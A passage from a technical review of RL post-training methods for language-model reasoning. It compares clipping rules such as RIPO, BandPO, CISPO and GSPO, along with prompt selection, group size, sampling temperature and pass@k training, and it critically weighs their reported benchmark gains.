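| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 3.5 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 13.8 | 25.7 | 27.1 | 26.8 | 28.4 | 27.8 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 11.5 | 28.5 | 30.6 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 34.5 | 38.5 |

On the largest model, GRPO's entropy fell almost to zero, DAPO's kept growing, and RIPO's fell at first and then settled at a moderate level. RIPO passed GRPO's 200-step AIME 2024 score in 40 steps, and its gradients had none of the sudden spikes that appeared with the other methods.

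The scores for single contests are noisy. Eight attempts at 30 problems make 240 answers, and if the model had a 50% chance of solving each problem, the standard error would be √(0.25/240), or 3.2 points. The paper's headline improvement of up to 60% on AIME 2024 is a rise from 11.3% to 18.3% on the smallest model, or about two problems. Averaging over seven contests reduces the standard error to at most 1.1 points for one method and 1.6 for the difference between two. RIPO led the best competitor by 0.6, 1.2, 1.7 and 3.2 points, and only the 3.2-point lead, on the 8-billion-parameter model, is large compared with this worst-case noise. It is harder to explain RIPO's first place on all four models by lucky sampling. However, the paper gives only one score per method and doesn't report the spread across training seeds, which can matter as much as sampling.

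The choice of δ also favoured RIPO slightly. The competing methods ran at their default settings, while the ablation of δ used AIME 2024, one of the seven test contests:

| Budgets for the two bounds | AIME 2024, mean@8 (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.02 for both | 40.8 |
| 0.05 for both | 43.8 |
| 0.08 for both | 42.1 |
| 0.05 and 0.04 | 41.7 |
| 0.05 and 0.02 | 28.8 |
| 0.08 and 0.04 | 27.9 |
| 0.08 and 0.02 | 27.5 |

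With equal budgets, RIPO scored well across a fourfold range of δ. But GMPO scored 41.7% on the same contest, so RIPO would not have led there at δ = 0.02.

In the last three rows, the reward dropped suddenly and entropy exploded. The paper is inconsistent about which bound had the larger budget in these runs. The row labels assign the larger number to the lower bound, but the text assigns it to the upper bound, so that probabilities could rise more easily than they could fall. The labels are probably swapped, because Park and colleagues showed that a loose upper bound and a tight lower one both raise entropy. Budgets of 0.08 above and 0.04 below give the upper side 1.4 times as much room as the lower side, the same ratio as *DAPO*'s 0.28 and 0.2. That ratio works with narrow fixed bounds but evidently fails with RIPO's much wider ones, so a trainer who uses RIPO should keep the two budgets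 close together.

The paper also measured pass@128 for the 8-billion-parameter model on two contests of 30 problems each, AIME 2025 and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT):

| Contest | Before training | GRPO | DAPO | DCPO | RIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 53.3 | 40.0 | 58.9 | 60.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 6.7 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 45.3 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that RIPO breaks through the base model's capacity limit, but the base model's scores are suspiciously low. It scored 16.7% on AIME with both 16 and 128 attempts, whereas the base models that Yue and colleagues tested kept solving new problems as attempts increased. It also did worse on average than the base model half its size. A mismatch with the prompt or the expected answer format could explain both results. If so, training would have fixed the format along with anything else the model learned.

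Comparing the trained models avoids this problem. RIPO covered two more AIME problems than GRPO and four or five more HMMT problems. It covered a third of a problem more than DCPO on AIME and between one and two more on HMMT. DAPO had the highest entropy and the lowest coverage of the trained models, which suggests that its extra variety was mostly errors. It might have done better with a smaller ε_high.

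RIPO also averaged 44.9% on programming tasks, compared with 39.7% for GRPO, and 43.4% on questions that require several searches, compared with 37.7% for GRPO. The paper did not test the other clipping rules on these tasks.

### Other bounds that depend on probability

Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *DCPO*, reach a similar rule from a different starting point, the noise that importance ratios add to the gradient estimate. They show that the added variance depends on the ratio's distance from 1, weighted by the token's current probability π, and they limit that product: |r − 1| × π ≤ ε. Since π equals r × π_old, this is a quadratic inequality in r, and its solution gives the bounds

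upper bound = ½ + ½√(1 + 4ε_high/π_old)

lower bound = ½ + ½√(1 − 4ε_low/π_old)

If the expression under the second root is negative, the method replaces it with zero, so the lower bound never drops below 0.5. It sets ε_high to 0.2 and ε_low to 0.16, which makes the rule agree with ordinary clipping for very likely tokens. It also caps all ratios at 10.

The table below shows how far a single batch can move a token's probability before the token's gradient stops. RIPO and BandPO use their default δ of 0.05, and the RIPO row includes the cap at 0.5.

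| Rule | 0.01 can rise to | 0.1 can rise to | 0.8 can rise to | 0.01 can fall to | 0.1 can fall to | 0.8 can fall to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clipping | 0.012 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.013 | 0.13 | no limit | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| RIPO | 0.032 | 0.17 | no limit | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| DCPO | 0.050 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| BandPO | 0.078 | 0.22 | 0.90 | almost 0 | 0.03 | 0.66 |

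The three newer rules treat rare tokens alike and differ most on common ones, where only BandPO is clearly stricter than ordinary clipping. To test whether this strictness matters, Li and colleagues loosened BandPO's bound for likely tokens to match Clip-Higher and left the rest unchanged. Average mean@32 fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points on all four of their models.

With the strict bound, BandPO beat Clip-Higher by 0.8 to 3.1 points on mean@32 and by 0.4 to 3.7 on pass@32. Li and colleagues ran every experiment three times but do not report the spread, so the smaller gains are uncertain. Their log of clipped tokens is more informative. In a 3-billion-parameter model, rewarded tokens with a probability below 0.2 made up about 20% of all clipped tokens under fixed bounds, and as much as 60% in the first 50 steps of GRPO. BandPO clipped about as many tokens as GRPO but almost none of these rewarded,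 low-probability ones, and it finished with an entropy of 0.2 instead of 0.02.

The evidence for DCPO is mixed. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its average mean@32 was 45.2%, against 42.4% for DAPO and 41.6% for GRPO. On the three other models, it scored within 0.4 points of DAPO, and on one of them it scored lower. The full method also smooths advantages over training and averages the loss differently, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the clipping bounds. When Yang and colleagues tested the bounds alone on the 7-billion-parameter model, the bounds still outperformed GRPO and DAPO. In the RIPO experiments, run by another team, DCPO beat DAPO on three of four models.

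All these rules loosen both bounds for rare tokens, although the experiments with fixed bounds favoured leaving the lower bound unchanged. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested each bound separately. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Clip-Higher and removed one or both bounds for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing only the upper bound kept entropy high but barely sped up learning. Removing only the lower bound made learning much faster at first, but then entropy collapsed and the reward dropped. Learning was fast and stable when both were removed, probably because the two changes push entropy in opposite directions and roughly cancel. The comparison used training reward, so it measures how efficiently the model learned, not how well it did on new problems.

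Qi and colleagues go further than RIPO with Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO). One version limits the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, whatever its starting value. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) writes this as a ratio bound of ε/π_old, where RIPO uses the square root of π_old. Under ordinary clipping, the largest permitted change is proportional to the token's probability. Under RIPO it is proportional to the square root of that probability, and under this version of DPPO it is constant. If the limit were 0.1, a token with probability 0.01 could rise to 0.11 in one batch. DPPO learned faster than Clip-Higher in five larger experiments and stayed stable throughout.

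None of these comparisons includes RIPO, BandPO and DPPO together, so the best exponent is unknown. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even divergence-based rules use one threshold for every position in a response. Li and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own method, since a routine connecting word and a decisive reasoning step probably need different thresholds.

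### Keeping the gradient past the bound

Instead of moving the bound, a trainer can change what happens when a token reaches it. The company MiniMax introduced CISPO with its model MiniMax-M1 (2025). CISPO limits the ratio only as a multiplier and never switches a token's gradient off. Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-Reasoner*, propose a close relative, Gradient-Preserving Clipping Policy Optimization (GPPO). ASPO, from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit*, keeps the usual cut-off but inverts the ratio for rewarded tokens. For bounds of 0.8 and 1.2, the multipliers on a token's gradient are:

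| Advantage | Ratio | Ordinary clipping | GPPO | CISPO | ASPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.3 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Positive | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.43 |
| Negative | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Negative | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

GPPO and CISPO differ only when a token's probability has moved against its advantage. Implementations of CISPO also vary, so the version a training library uses is worth checking. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of language models as bargaining agents, caps the multiplier at 5 and sets no lower limit.

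Both methods keep pushing a rewarded rare token up at full strength, however far it has already risen. They also keep pushing a penalised token down at full strength, which is the main objection to them. *From log π to π* (2026) argues that the gradient for a penalised token grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. This is true of the gradient with respect to the probability, but the gradient with respect to the logits, which the network computes, stays bounded. However, the logit gradient does not fade as the token's probability approaches zero, whereas multiplying it by an unrestricted ratio would make it fade.

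The two available tests of CISPO gave conflicting results on its stability. Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with CISPO, GPPO and Clip-Higher. All three runs were stable, CISPO beat Clip-Higher on AIME 2024, and GPPO did best on both mathematics and programming. Each result comes from a single training curve. The high scores of the finished Klear-Reasoner model are weak evidence about GPPO, because the model had already reached 75.6% on AIME 2024 after supervised training, and reinforcement learning raised this to 83.2%.

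Qi and colleagues tested CISPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable method should have brought accuracy close to 100%. With CISPO, performance collapsed, even sooner than in a run with no limit on the ratio. CISPO also collapsed in one of their runs with a 30-billion-parameter model.

They then looked for the smallest restriction that would stabilise the unlimited version, and found that it was enough to block only the penalties that had lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more. These made up at most 0.5% of updates. A rare token's probability is too low to fall that far. Trainers may therefore be able to keep rare tokens' gradients safely if they still prevent large drops in the probability of likely tokens, a distinction that CISPO and GPPO do not make.

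In the one test of GPPO by another team, Cai and colleagues used Qwen3-8B-Base and measured an average of 34.4% over six contests, compared with 31.2% for GRPO, 34.0% for Clip-Cov and 41.9% for RIPO.

### Inverting the ratio

All tokens in a GRPO rollout share one advantage, so only the ratio makes their updates differ in strength. Among rewarded tokens, the ratio gives the largest weights to those whose probability has already risen. A token whose probability has dropped from 0.9 to 0.1 since sampling gets a weight of only 1/9, although it most needs reinforcing. To correct this, ASPO inverts the weight to 9 and then caps it without cutting off the gradient.

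Wang and colleagues first tested whether the ratios helped training by setting every ratio to 1 in an otherwise ordinary GRPO run on Qwen3-4B. Final accuracy was about the same, entropy fell more slowly, and the model repeated itself less.

ASPO then beat GRPO on all four models in mathematics:

| Model | GRPO | ASPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 53.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.6 | 65.0 |
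| Qwen3-8B | 63.3 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.8 | 71.8 |

The figures are average percentage accuracies over six tests. The AIME scores come from 64 attempts per problem, so they are steadier than RIPO's. The gains in coverage were less consistent. On AIME 2024, pass@64 was the same for both methods on three of the four models. On AIME 2025, ASPO solved two to four more problems at least once in 64 attempts on three models, and the same number on the fourth.

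ASPO addresses a different problem from RIPO. It strengthens rewarded tokens whose probability has dropped since sampling, whether they were common or rare. A rare token whose probability is rising still loses its gradient at the same upper bound, and until then it gets a smaller weight than under GRPO. Entropy probably falls more slowly because tokens that are already rising are reinforced less. The inverted ratio no longer corrects for old rollouts, so ASPO is riskier for data from much older policies. None of the other studies discussed here tested ASPO.

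### Clipping whole responses

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), by Zheng and colleagues (2025), replaces the token ratios with one ratio per response, the geometric mean of its token ratios. The algorithm keeps or drops each response as a whole. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) motivates this change by noting that every token ratio in a long response can lie within its bounds while the product of these ratios reaches 10⁵⁰.

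Averaging over the tokens brings the ratio very close to 1, so the clipping range has to be narrow. Yang and colleagues used bounds of 1 − 0.0003 and 1 + 0.0004. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a single token that becomes 50% more likely reaches the upper bound if nothing else changes. In a response of 2,000 tokens, the token's probability could more than double before reaching the bound. How much a rare token's probability can rise therefore depends on the response's length and on what happens to the other tokens. If the response passes the bound, every token in it loses its gradient, including those whose probabilities have barely changed.

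Yang and colleagues found that GSPO discarded more than 11% of tokens on a 7-billion-parameter model and more than 15% on a 14-billion-parameter one, far more than the token-level methods. It scored slightly higher than DAPO on the smaller model (43.3% against 42.4%) and clearly lower on the larger (33.5% against 38.9%). In the RIPO experiments, GSPO beat GRPO on all four models and DAPO on two. Both teams were promoting a competing method, but in both sets of results GSPO improved on GRPO and did not reliably improve on Clip-Higher.

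### Deciding whether to switch

These methods make little difference unless the trainer does several updates per batch. If it does, and the log of clipped tokens shows that a large share are rewarded tokens with probability below 0.2, switching to a probability-dependent bound may be worthwhile. BandPO has the best evidence so far, because its experiments were repeated and its strict treatment of likely tokens passed a separate test. RIPO is simpler to program, since it needs only a square root and the sampled token's probability, which the trainer already has. A cautious first run would use δ = 0.05 for both bounds and the cap at 0.5, with a Clip-Higher run on the same seeds for comparison.

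## Choosing prompts, group size and temperature

Clipping rules only matter for rollouts that carry a learning signal. Whether a group carries one depends on which prompts the trainer draws, how many rollouts each prompt gets and how randomly the policy samples. Only groups with mixed outcomes teach GRPO anything, and the formula given earlier for groups of eight extends to any group size G. For a prompt with success rate p, the chance of a mixed group is

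1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The two subtracted terms are the chances that every rollout succeeds and that every rollout fails. The table shows the probability of a mixed group. Its last three columns fix the number of rollouts at 64 and give the average number of mixed groups when the trainer spreads those rollouts over eight, four or one prompts of the same difficulty.

| Success rate | Mixed at G = 8 | Mixed at G = 16 | Mixed at G = 64 | Per 64 rollouts, G = 8 | Per 64 rollouts, G = 16 | Per 64 rollouts, G = 64 |
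|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% | 4.56 | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% | 7.94 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% | 2.69 | 2.24 | 0.96 |

At a success rate of 1%, a group of 64 is six times as likely to be mixed as a group of eight, but it takes eight times as many rollouts. Larger groups don't find more rare solutions for the same number of rollouts, since 64 rollouts contain 0.64 correct ones on average however the trainer divides them. But a single correct rollout gets more weight in a larger group, with an advantage of +7.94 in a group of 64 compared with +2.65 in a group of eight. A larger group also gives a more accurate estimate of the prompt's success rate, which makes the update less noisy.

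### What dynamic sampling costs

Dynamic sampling fills each batch with mixed groups only. In *DAPO*'s table, which adds techniques one at a time, it brought the largest gain, from 42% to 50% on AIME 2024. The share of prompts that the policy always solved had grown throughout training, so ordinary batches contained fewer mixed groups and their gradients became noisier.

A full batch in that run held 8,192 rollouts. Filling it takes 16,384 rollouts if half of all groups are mixed, and 40,960 if a fifth are. *DAPO* argues that this need not slow training much, because a system that alternates between sampling and updating spends most of its time waiting for the longest responses anyway. Its run also reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling. The argument is weaker for systems that generate text continuously, where every discarded rollout takes the place of a useful one. *DAPO*'s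 headline claim is that it beat DeepSeek's result in half the training steps, but this count of updates excludes the discarded rollouts.

The eight-point gain may not carry over to other set-ups. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, the full DAPO recipe did no better than the Clip-Higher run described earlier. Both runs averaged 44.0% accuracy, and pass@64 was 73.2% for DAPO and 73.8% for Clip-Higher.

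All-wrong groups have zero advantages in plain GRPO, so dropping them doesn't reduce the training signal from the hardest problems. With 16 rollouts per group, a prompt with a 1% success rate contributes on 15% of its visits and a prompt with a 50% success rate on nearly all of them, whether or not the trainer filters. The hard prompt contributes about one-seventh as often, and getting one useful group from it takes 108 rollouts on average. Filtering makes a difference only if the objective has terms that apply to every group, such as a KL penalty.

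### Giving hard prompts more weight

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, argue that dynamic sampling disadvantages hard prompts. They prove that, for a prompt with success rate p and G rollouts, training only on mixed groups multiplies the average advantage of correct responses by 1/(1 − p^(G−1)) and that of wrong responses by 1/(1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)). At a success rate of 10%, the factors are 1.00 and 1.92 with eight rollouts, and the second falls to 1.26 with 16. They conclude that the model learns to avoid the failures it has seen instead of building on its rare successes.

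The theorem is correct but doesn't support the conclusion. Filtering removes the zero advantages from all-wrong groups from the average for wrong responses, and leaves every other advantage unchanged. If one of eight rollouts is correct, it still gets +2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each, so the advantages in the group sum to zero.

Their remedy does change that balance by doubling the advantage of correct responses in any group where fewer than half are correct, so the lone success gets +5.29 against a total of −2.65 for the failures. On Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, the method beat GRPO, DAPO and GSPO by about five points or more in average accuracy over seven mathematics tests, and by almost six in average pass@k. With the larger model, it solved at least four more AIME 2024 problems than any competitor. The gains in both reliability and coverage are sizeable, but the runs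 lasted only 200 steps, and the scores come from each method's best checkpoint. Doubling advantages also makes the updates larger, so a fair comparison would include DAPO with a higher learning rate.

Another approach is to use fewer rollouts on prompts that turn out to be useless. *Pilot-Commit*, the method in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), samples a few pilot rollouts for each prompt in a large set to estimate its success rate. It then uses the remaining rollouts only on prompts whose rate lies in a chosen range, and trains on both sets of rollouts together. The range favours hard prompts with an occasional success over nearly solved ones, because the hard prompts are about to become more informative and the nearly solved ones have already been through that phase.

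A pilot saves compute on prompts the policy can't solve, but it also rejects many that are merely hard. With four pilot rollouts, a prompt with a 1% success rate shows a success only 3.9% of the time. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) shares one rollout budget across the whole run, so a prompt can get more rollouts in one pass over the data and fewer in another. Its theory assigns each prompt a fixed value for extra rollouts, but in practice that value changes as the policy improves, so a trainer would have to keep re-estimating it.

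### Group size under a fixed budget

The total number of rollouts is the number of prompts per batch times the number of rollouts per prompt times the number of batches. With a million rollouts and 32 prompts per batch, a run can have about 3,900 batches at eight rollouts per prompt, but only 61 at 512.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to measure this trade-off in *IsoCompute Playbook*, with one update per batch throughout. They trained their main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately on easy problems, which it solved 30% to 60% of the time, and on hard ones, which it solved at most once in 16 attempts. The model improved quickly and then levelled off with small groups, while with larger groups it improved more slowly at first but for longer. The best group size therefore grew with the compute budget, up to a limit. On easy problems, 512 rollouts per prompt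 did best at the largest budgets, and groups of 2,048 brought no further gain.

On hard problems, the limit was lower, and groups of 512 ended with worse accuracy than smaller ones, even though a large group is much more likely to include a success. Cheng and colleagues explain that large groups use much of the budget on prompts that still produce no signal, while small groups allow more updates on prompts that do.

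The best group size also depends on whether the goal is to solve a problem at least once in four attempts (pass@4) or in all four. On hard problems, the best group size was larger for pass@4 than for the stricter score, while on easy problems it was smaller. For problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, larger groups raised coverage but lowered average accuracy. A trainer who wants new solutions should therefore use larger groups on hard problems than one who wants reliable answers.

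Large groups also spread the improvement more evenly across problems. When Cheng and colleagues compared groups of eight and 128 at equal compute, the smaller groups sharpened the policy on some problems and left others unsolved. Even some easy problems, which the model had solved at least 30% of the time before training, ended with success rates near zero. The researchers attribute this to interference, in which an update for one problem damages performance on another. Their theory predicts that, without interference, more updates would work better than larger groups, but they observed the opposite.

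The best group size of 512 rollouts per prompt is unlikely to transfer to other models or datasets. With two other models, accuracy on easy problems stalled or fell at 128 rollouts per prompt. With only 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best size for the main model dropped to 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting.

The number of prompts per batch mattered less than group size on easy problems, where varying it changed the validation score by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for group size. On hard problems, the changes were 2.2% and 3.1%, too close to tell which setting matters more, because sampling error alone can reach 1.4 points with 300 validation problems and four attempts at each. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the group size first, then the smallest number of prompts that keeps training stable.

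The learning rate has to change with the batch size. In one study, the best results came from scaling it with the square root of the number of rollouts per batch, from 0.000001 at 1,024 rollouts to about 0.0000028 at 8,192. Comparing group sizes at a single learning rate can therefore favour whichever size that rate happens to suit.

A theoretical result points towards small groups. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound on sampling error for training on human preferences, and for the same compute the bound strongly favours more prompts over more rollouts per prompt. When processing a new prompt takes much more compute than generating another response, the best number of rollouts per prompt rises with the two-thirds power of the ratio between them, so an eightfold increase in the ratio multiplies the best number by four. Mathematics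 prompts are short and their solutions long, which keeps the ratio low. The bound does not contradict the experiments, because it concerns sampling error rather than finding rare successes or limiting interference.

### Difficulty and variety of the training problems

When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on 5,000 problems that it had never solved in 128 attempts, it lost much of its ability to solve easier ones. Replacing half of the hard problems with problems of medium difficulty largely prevented this and reduced accuracy on the hard ones only slightly. Adding problems that the model already solved 60% to 90% of the time did not help and sometimes hurt.

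Difficulty also determines how training goes wrong. On the easy set, entropy tended to collapse, and the runs did best with an entropy bonus and a KL penalty. On the hard set, the same two terms made training unstable, and Cheng and colleagues removed both, as they did for mixtures.

In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested common techniques on sets of 5,000 easy, medium and hard problems, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They removed many true-or-false questions because models often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Models that had already had extensive post-training gained only about two points from further reinforcement learning, so differences between settings will probably be small when training starts from such a model.

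Their most useful result on difficulty is that removing the division by the standard deviation made training on easy data more stable and made little difference on hard data. On easy data, nearly all rewards soon became equal, so the standard deviation shrank and dividing by it produced very large updates. The effect is strong when the standard deviation comes from the whole batch. If 99% of a batch is correct, the standard deviation is 0.0995, and a wrong answer gets an advantage of about −10.

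Liu and colleagues nevertheless recommend subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation, which worked better in their tests than dividing by the group's own. This combination has the same weakness on nearly solved data. If seven of eight rollouts are correct in the batch above, the wrong one gets an advantage of −8.8, compared with −2.65 under ordinary GRPO. Removing such prompts or skipping the division is safer.

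The variety of the problems affects coverage more than average accuracy. *Revisiting Entropy* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on subsets of *DAPO*'s problems, with one update per batch. It chose some subsets at random and built others of the same size from the largest of 1,000 clusters of similar problems, which made them less varied. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Training problems | Selection | Mean@64 | Pass@64 | Final entropy |
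|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 17,000 | All | 44.1 | 74.4 | 0.118 |
| 1,246 | Random | 44.1 | 75.1 | 0.090 |
| 1,246 | Largest clusters | 44.0 | 72.0 | 0.086 |
| 616 | Random | 41.2 | 71.8 | 0.029 |
| 616 | Largest clusters | 45.1 | 69.6 | 0.024 |

Training on the 616 clustered problems matched the full set's average accuracy, which the paper emphasises, but lowered coverage by almost five points. With batches of 256 prompts, each of those problems came back every two or three batches, so the policy could easily have converged on one solution to each. Training on about 1,200 randomly chosen problems preserved both average accuracy and coverage. Each row is a single run, and the random set of 616 did surprisingly badly on average accuracy, so differences of a point or two between rows mean little.

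### Updates per batch

In *Revisiting Entropy*, a run with two updates per batch fell between the runs with one and four updates that came up earlier:

| Updates per batch | Mean@64, mathematics | Pass@64, mathematics | Mean@64, programming | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 7.9 | 0.118 |
| 2 | 44.8 | 73.2 | 10.7 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 12.4 | 0.018 |

Entropy fell most between one and two updates. With more updates, reward on the training problems rose more than test scores did, which suggests overfitting. But going from one update to four also raised average accuracy on programming, which was not in the training data, by more than four points. Extra updates can therefore still help when reliable answers matter more than coverage.

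### Sampling temperature

Temperature controls how randomly the policy samples. The sampling program divides every logit by the temperature T before applying the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. The three-token example from earlier shows the effect:

| Temperature | Common, correct | Wrong | Rare, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
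| 0.7 | 96.3% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| 1.0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1.2 | 85.4% | 12.5% | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | 79.0% | 17.0% | 3.9% |

A temperature of 1.2 doubles the rare token's chance of appearing, but it also makes the wrong token more common. These errors add up over a long response. If a solution has 20 such positions and a wrong token at any of them spoils it, the success rate falls from 15% at a temperature of 1 to 7% at 1.2. On a prompt that the policy nearly always solves, a few more failures produce more mixed groups. On a hard prompt, the higher temperature can eliminate the few successes, unless the rare tokens lead to solutions that the common ones never reach.

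Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *STARE*, a paper on controlling entropy, that a higher sampling temperature delays collapse without preventing it. They give no experiment or citation for this, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. With two tokens at a temperature of 1, the likelier one reaches 99% once its logit is 4.6 higher than the other's. At 1.2, the gap has to reach 5.5. A higher temperature changes how the policy samples from its logits, but training still pushes them apart, so the policy becomes just as deterministic a little later.

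There is little direct evidence on the best training temperature. *Revisiting Entropy*, *Tricks or Traps?* and *STARE* all report training at a temperature of 1 or very near it, and none lists temperature among its ablations. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature only after training, which recovered little coverage. Trainers who want to know the effect have to measure it themselves, evaluating every run at the same temperature. Otherwise the comparison mixes what the policy learned with the randomness of sampling at test time.

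Two implementation details can cancel the benefit. First, the training program must compute probabilities at the same temperature as the sampler. If it uses 1 while the sampler uses 1.2, the rare token's importance ratio is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5, before any update. Second, many samplers keep only the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, called top-p. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.99, which is close to the setting in *Tricks or Traps?*, the common and wrong tokens already reach that share, so the rare one can never appear. *Revisiting Entropy* and *STARE* avoid this by setting top-p to 1.

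### Training on pass@k

Ordinary RLVR maximises the average success rate. A trainer who cares about coverage can maximise pass@k instead, as Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*. For a prompt with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its slope with respect to p is

k × (1 − p)^(k−1)

This slope is the prompt's weight relative to ordinary training. For k = 8, it is 7.5 at a success rate of 1%, 0.06 at 50% and nearly zero at 90%. The objective thus shifts training towards hard prompts and almost entirely away from those that the policy already solves half the time.

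The same weight can be estimated from the group. A correct rollout matters to pass@k only if the k − 1 attempts alongside it all fail. With c correct rollouts out of G, the chance of this is C(G − c, k − 1)/C(G − 1, k − 1). For G = 8 and k = 4, a correct rollout gets a weight of 1 if it is the only one, 0.57 if there are two, 0.11 if there are four and 0 if there are six.

Pass@k training cannot help with a prompt that never yields a success. It also does little to reward reliability, since a success rate of 50% already gives a pass@8 of 99.6%. It puts the most weight on isolated successes, which are the most likely to be lucky guesses. It suits a stage of training meant to widen coverage, followed by ordinary training to make the answers reliable.

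### Faster learning or a higher ceiling?

Most of the comparisons above end after a few hundred steps, and a setting that learns faster need not end up better. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to separate the two in a study of more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the success rate R on held-out problems to the compute C with the curve

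R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which a run has achieved half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, a run at twice C_mid has achieved 80% of its total gain.

On an 8-billion-parameter model, the order of the training problems, the loss averaging method and advantage normalisation mostly affected how fast the model learned. The normalisation result fits Liu and colleagues' finding that dividing by the standard deviation matters mainly on easy data. Replacing *DAPO*'s clipped loss with CISPO or GSPO raised the performance ceiling considerably, a large-scale success for CISPO, whose other results have been mixed. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024)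 notes that larger batches in this study also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress, as Cheng and colleagues found for larger groups.

The final recipe, ScaleRL, samples continuously during training, with the trainer at most eight updates ahead of the sampler. It also drops groups in which all rewards are equal. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the next 50,000. This is strong evidence that a stable run can be extrapolated, but the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which is more than many practitioners can use in total. The fits also track average accuracy, so the ceiling A does not measure coverage.

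### An order for trying these choices

With a fixed budget, the cheapest and best-supported choices should come first.

1. Set the budget in generated rollouts, including those that filtering will discard. Otherwise dynamic sampling looks free.

2. Sample each candidate prompt 16 times with the starting model. For 5,000 prompts this takes 80,000 rollouts, about ten of *DAPO*'s unfiltered batches. Remove the prompts that the model always solves, and mix hard problems with medium ones. Keep at least a thousand or so varied problems.

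3. Run a baseline with 16 rollouts per prompt, one update per batch, a temperature of 1 and no truncation.

4. If many groups are all correct, replace those prompts before paying for dynamic sampling. If many are all wrong, try a short pilot stage or add easier problems. Use dynamic sampling when the share of mixed groups still varies so much that the batches become noisy.

5. Compare group sizes of 8, 16 and 64 at the same total number of rollouts, adjusting the learning rate to the batch. Let the runs continue until the small groups level off, because stopping early favours them.

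6. Try two updates per batch if generating rollouts is the bottleneck. Go back to one if pass@k falls by more than the gain in mean@k is worth.

7. Test a temperature such as 1.1 or 1.2 only if the policy solves most prompts but its rollouts are too alike. On hard prompts, check first that the success rate survives the change.

8. Leave extra weight for rare successes and pass@k training until last. Both depend on the verifier being right about a handful of unusual responses, so someone should read a sample of those responses first.

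## Holding entropy within a range

Clipping bounds, prompts and sampling temperature all influence entropy, but a trainer sets them in advance and they don't adjust as entropy changes. Other methods control entropy directly, ideally by measuring it during training and correcting it when it leaves a chosen range. Several now do this reliably, but their gains in accuracy are less certain, and making a single update per batch often has much of the same effect.

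### The entropy bonus

The oldest method adds a bonus to the objective, equal to β times the policy's entropy. By a formula that Luo and colleagues derive, the bonus pushes each token's logit by

β × π × (−log π − H)

where π is the token's probability and H is the entropy at that position. The bracket is positive for tokens that are more surprising than average. In the three-token example, the push is −0.227β for the common token, +0.185β for the wrong one and +0.042β for the rare correct one. The formula contains no reward, so the bonus raises the wrong token's logit more than four times as strongly as the rare correct token's.

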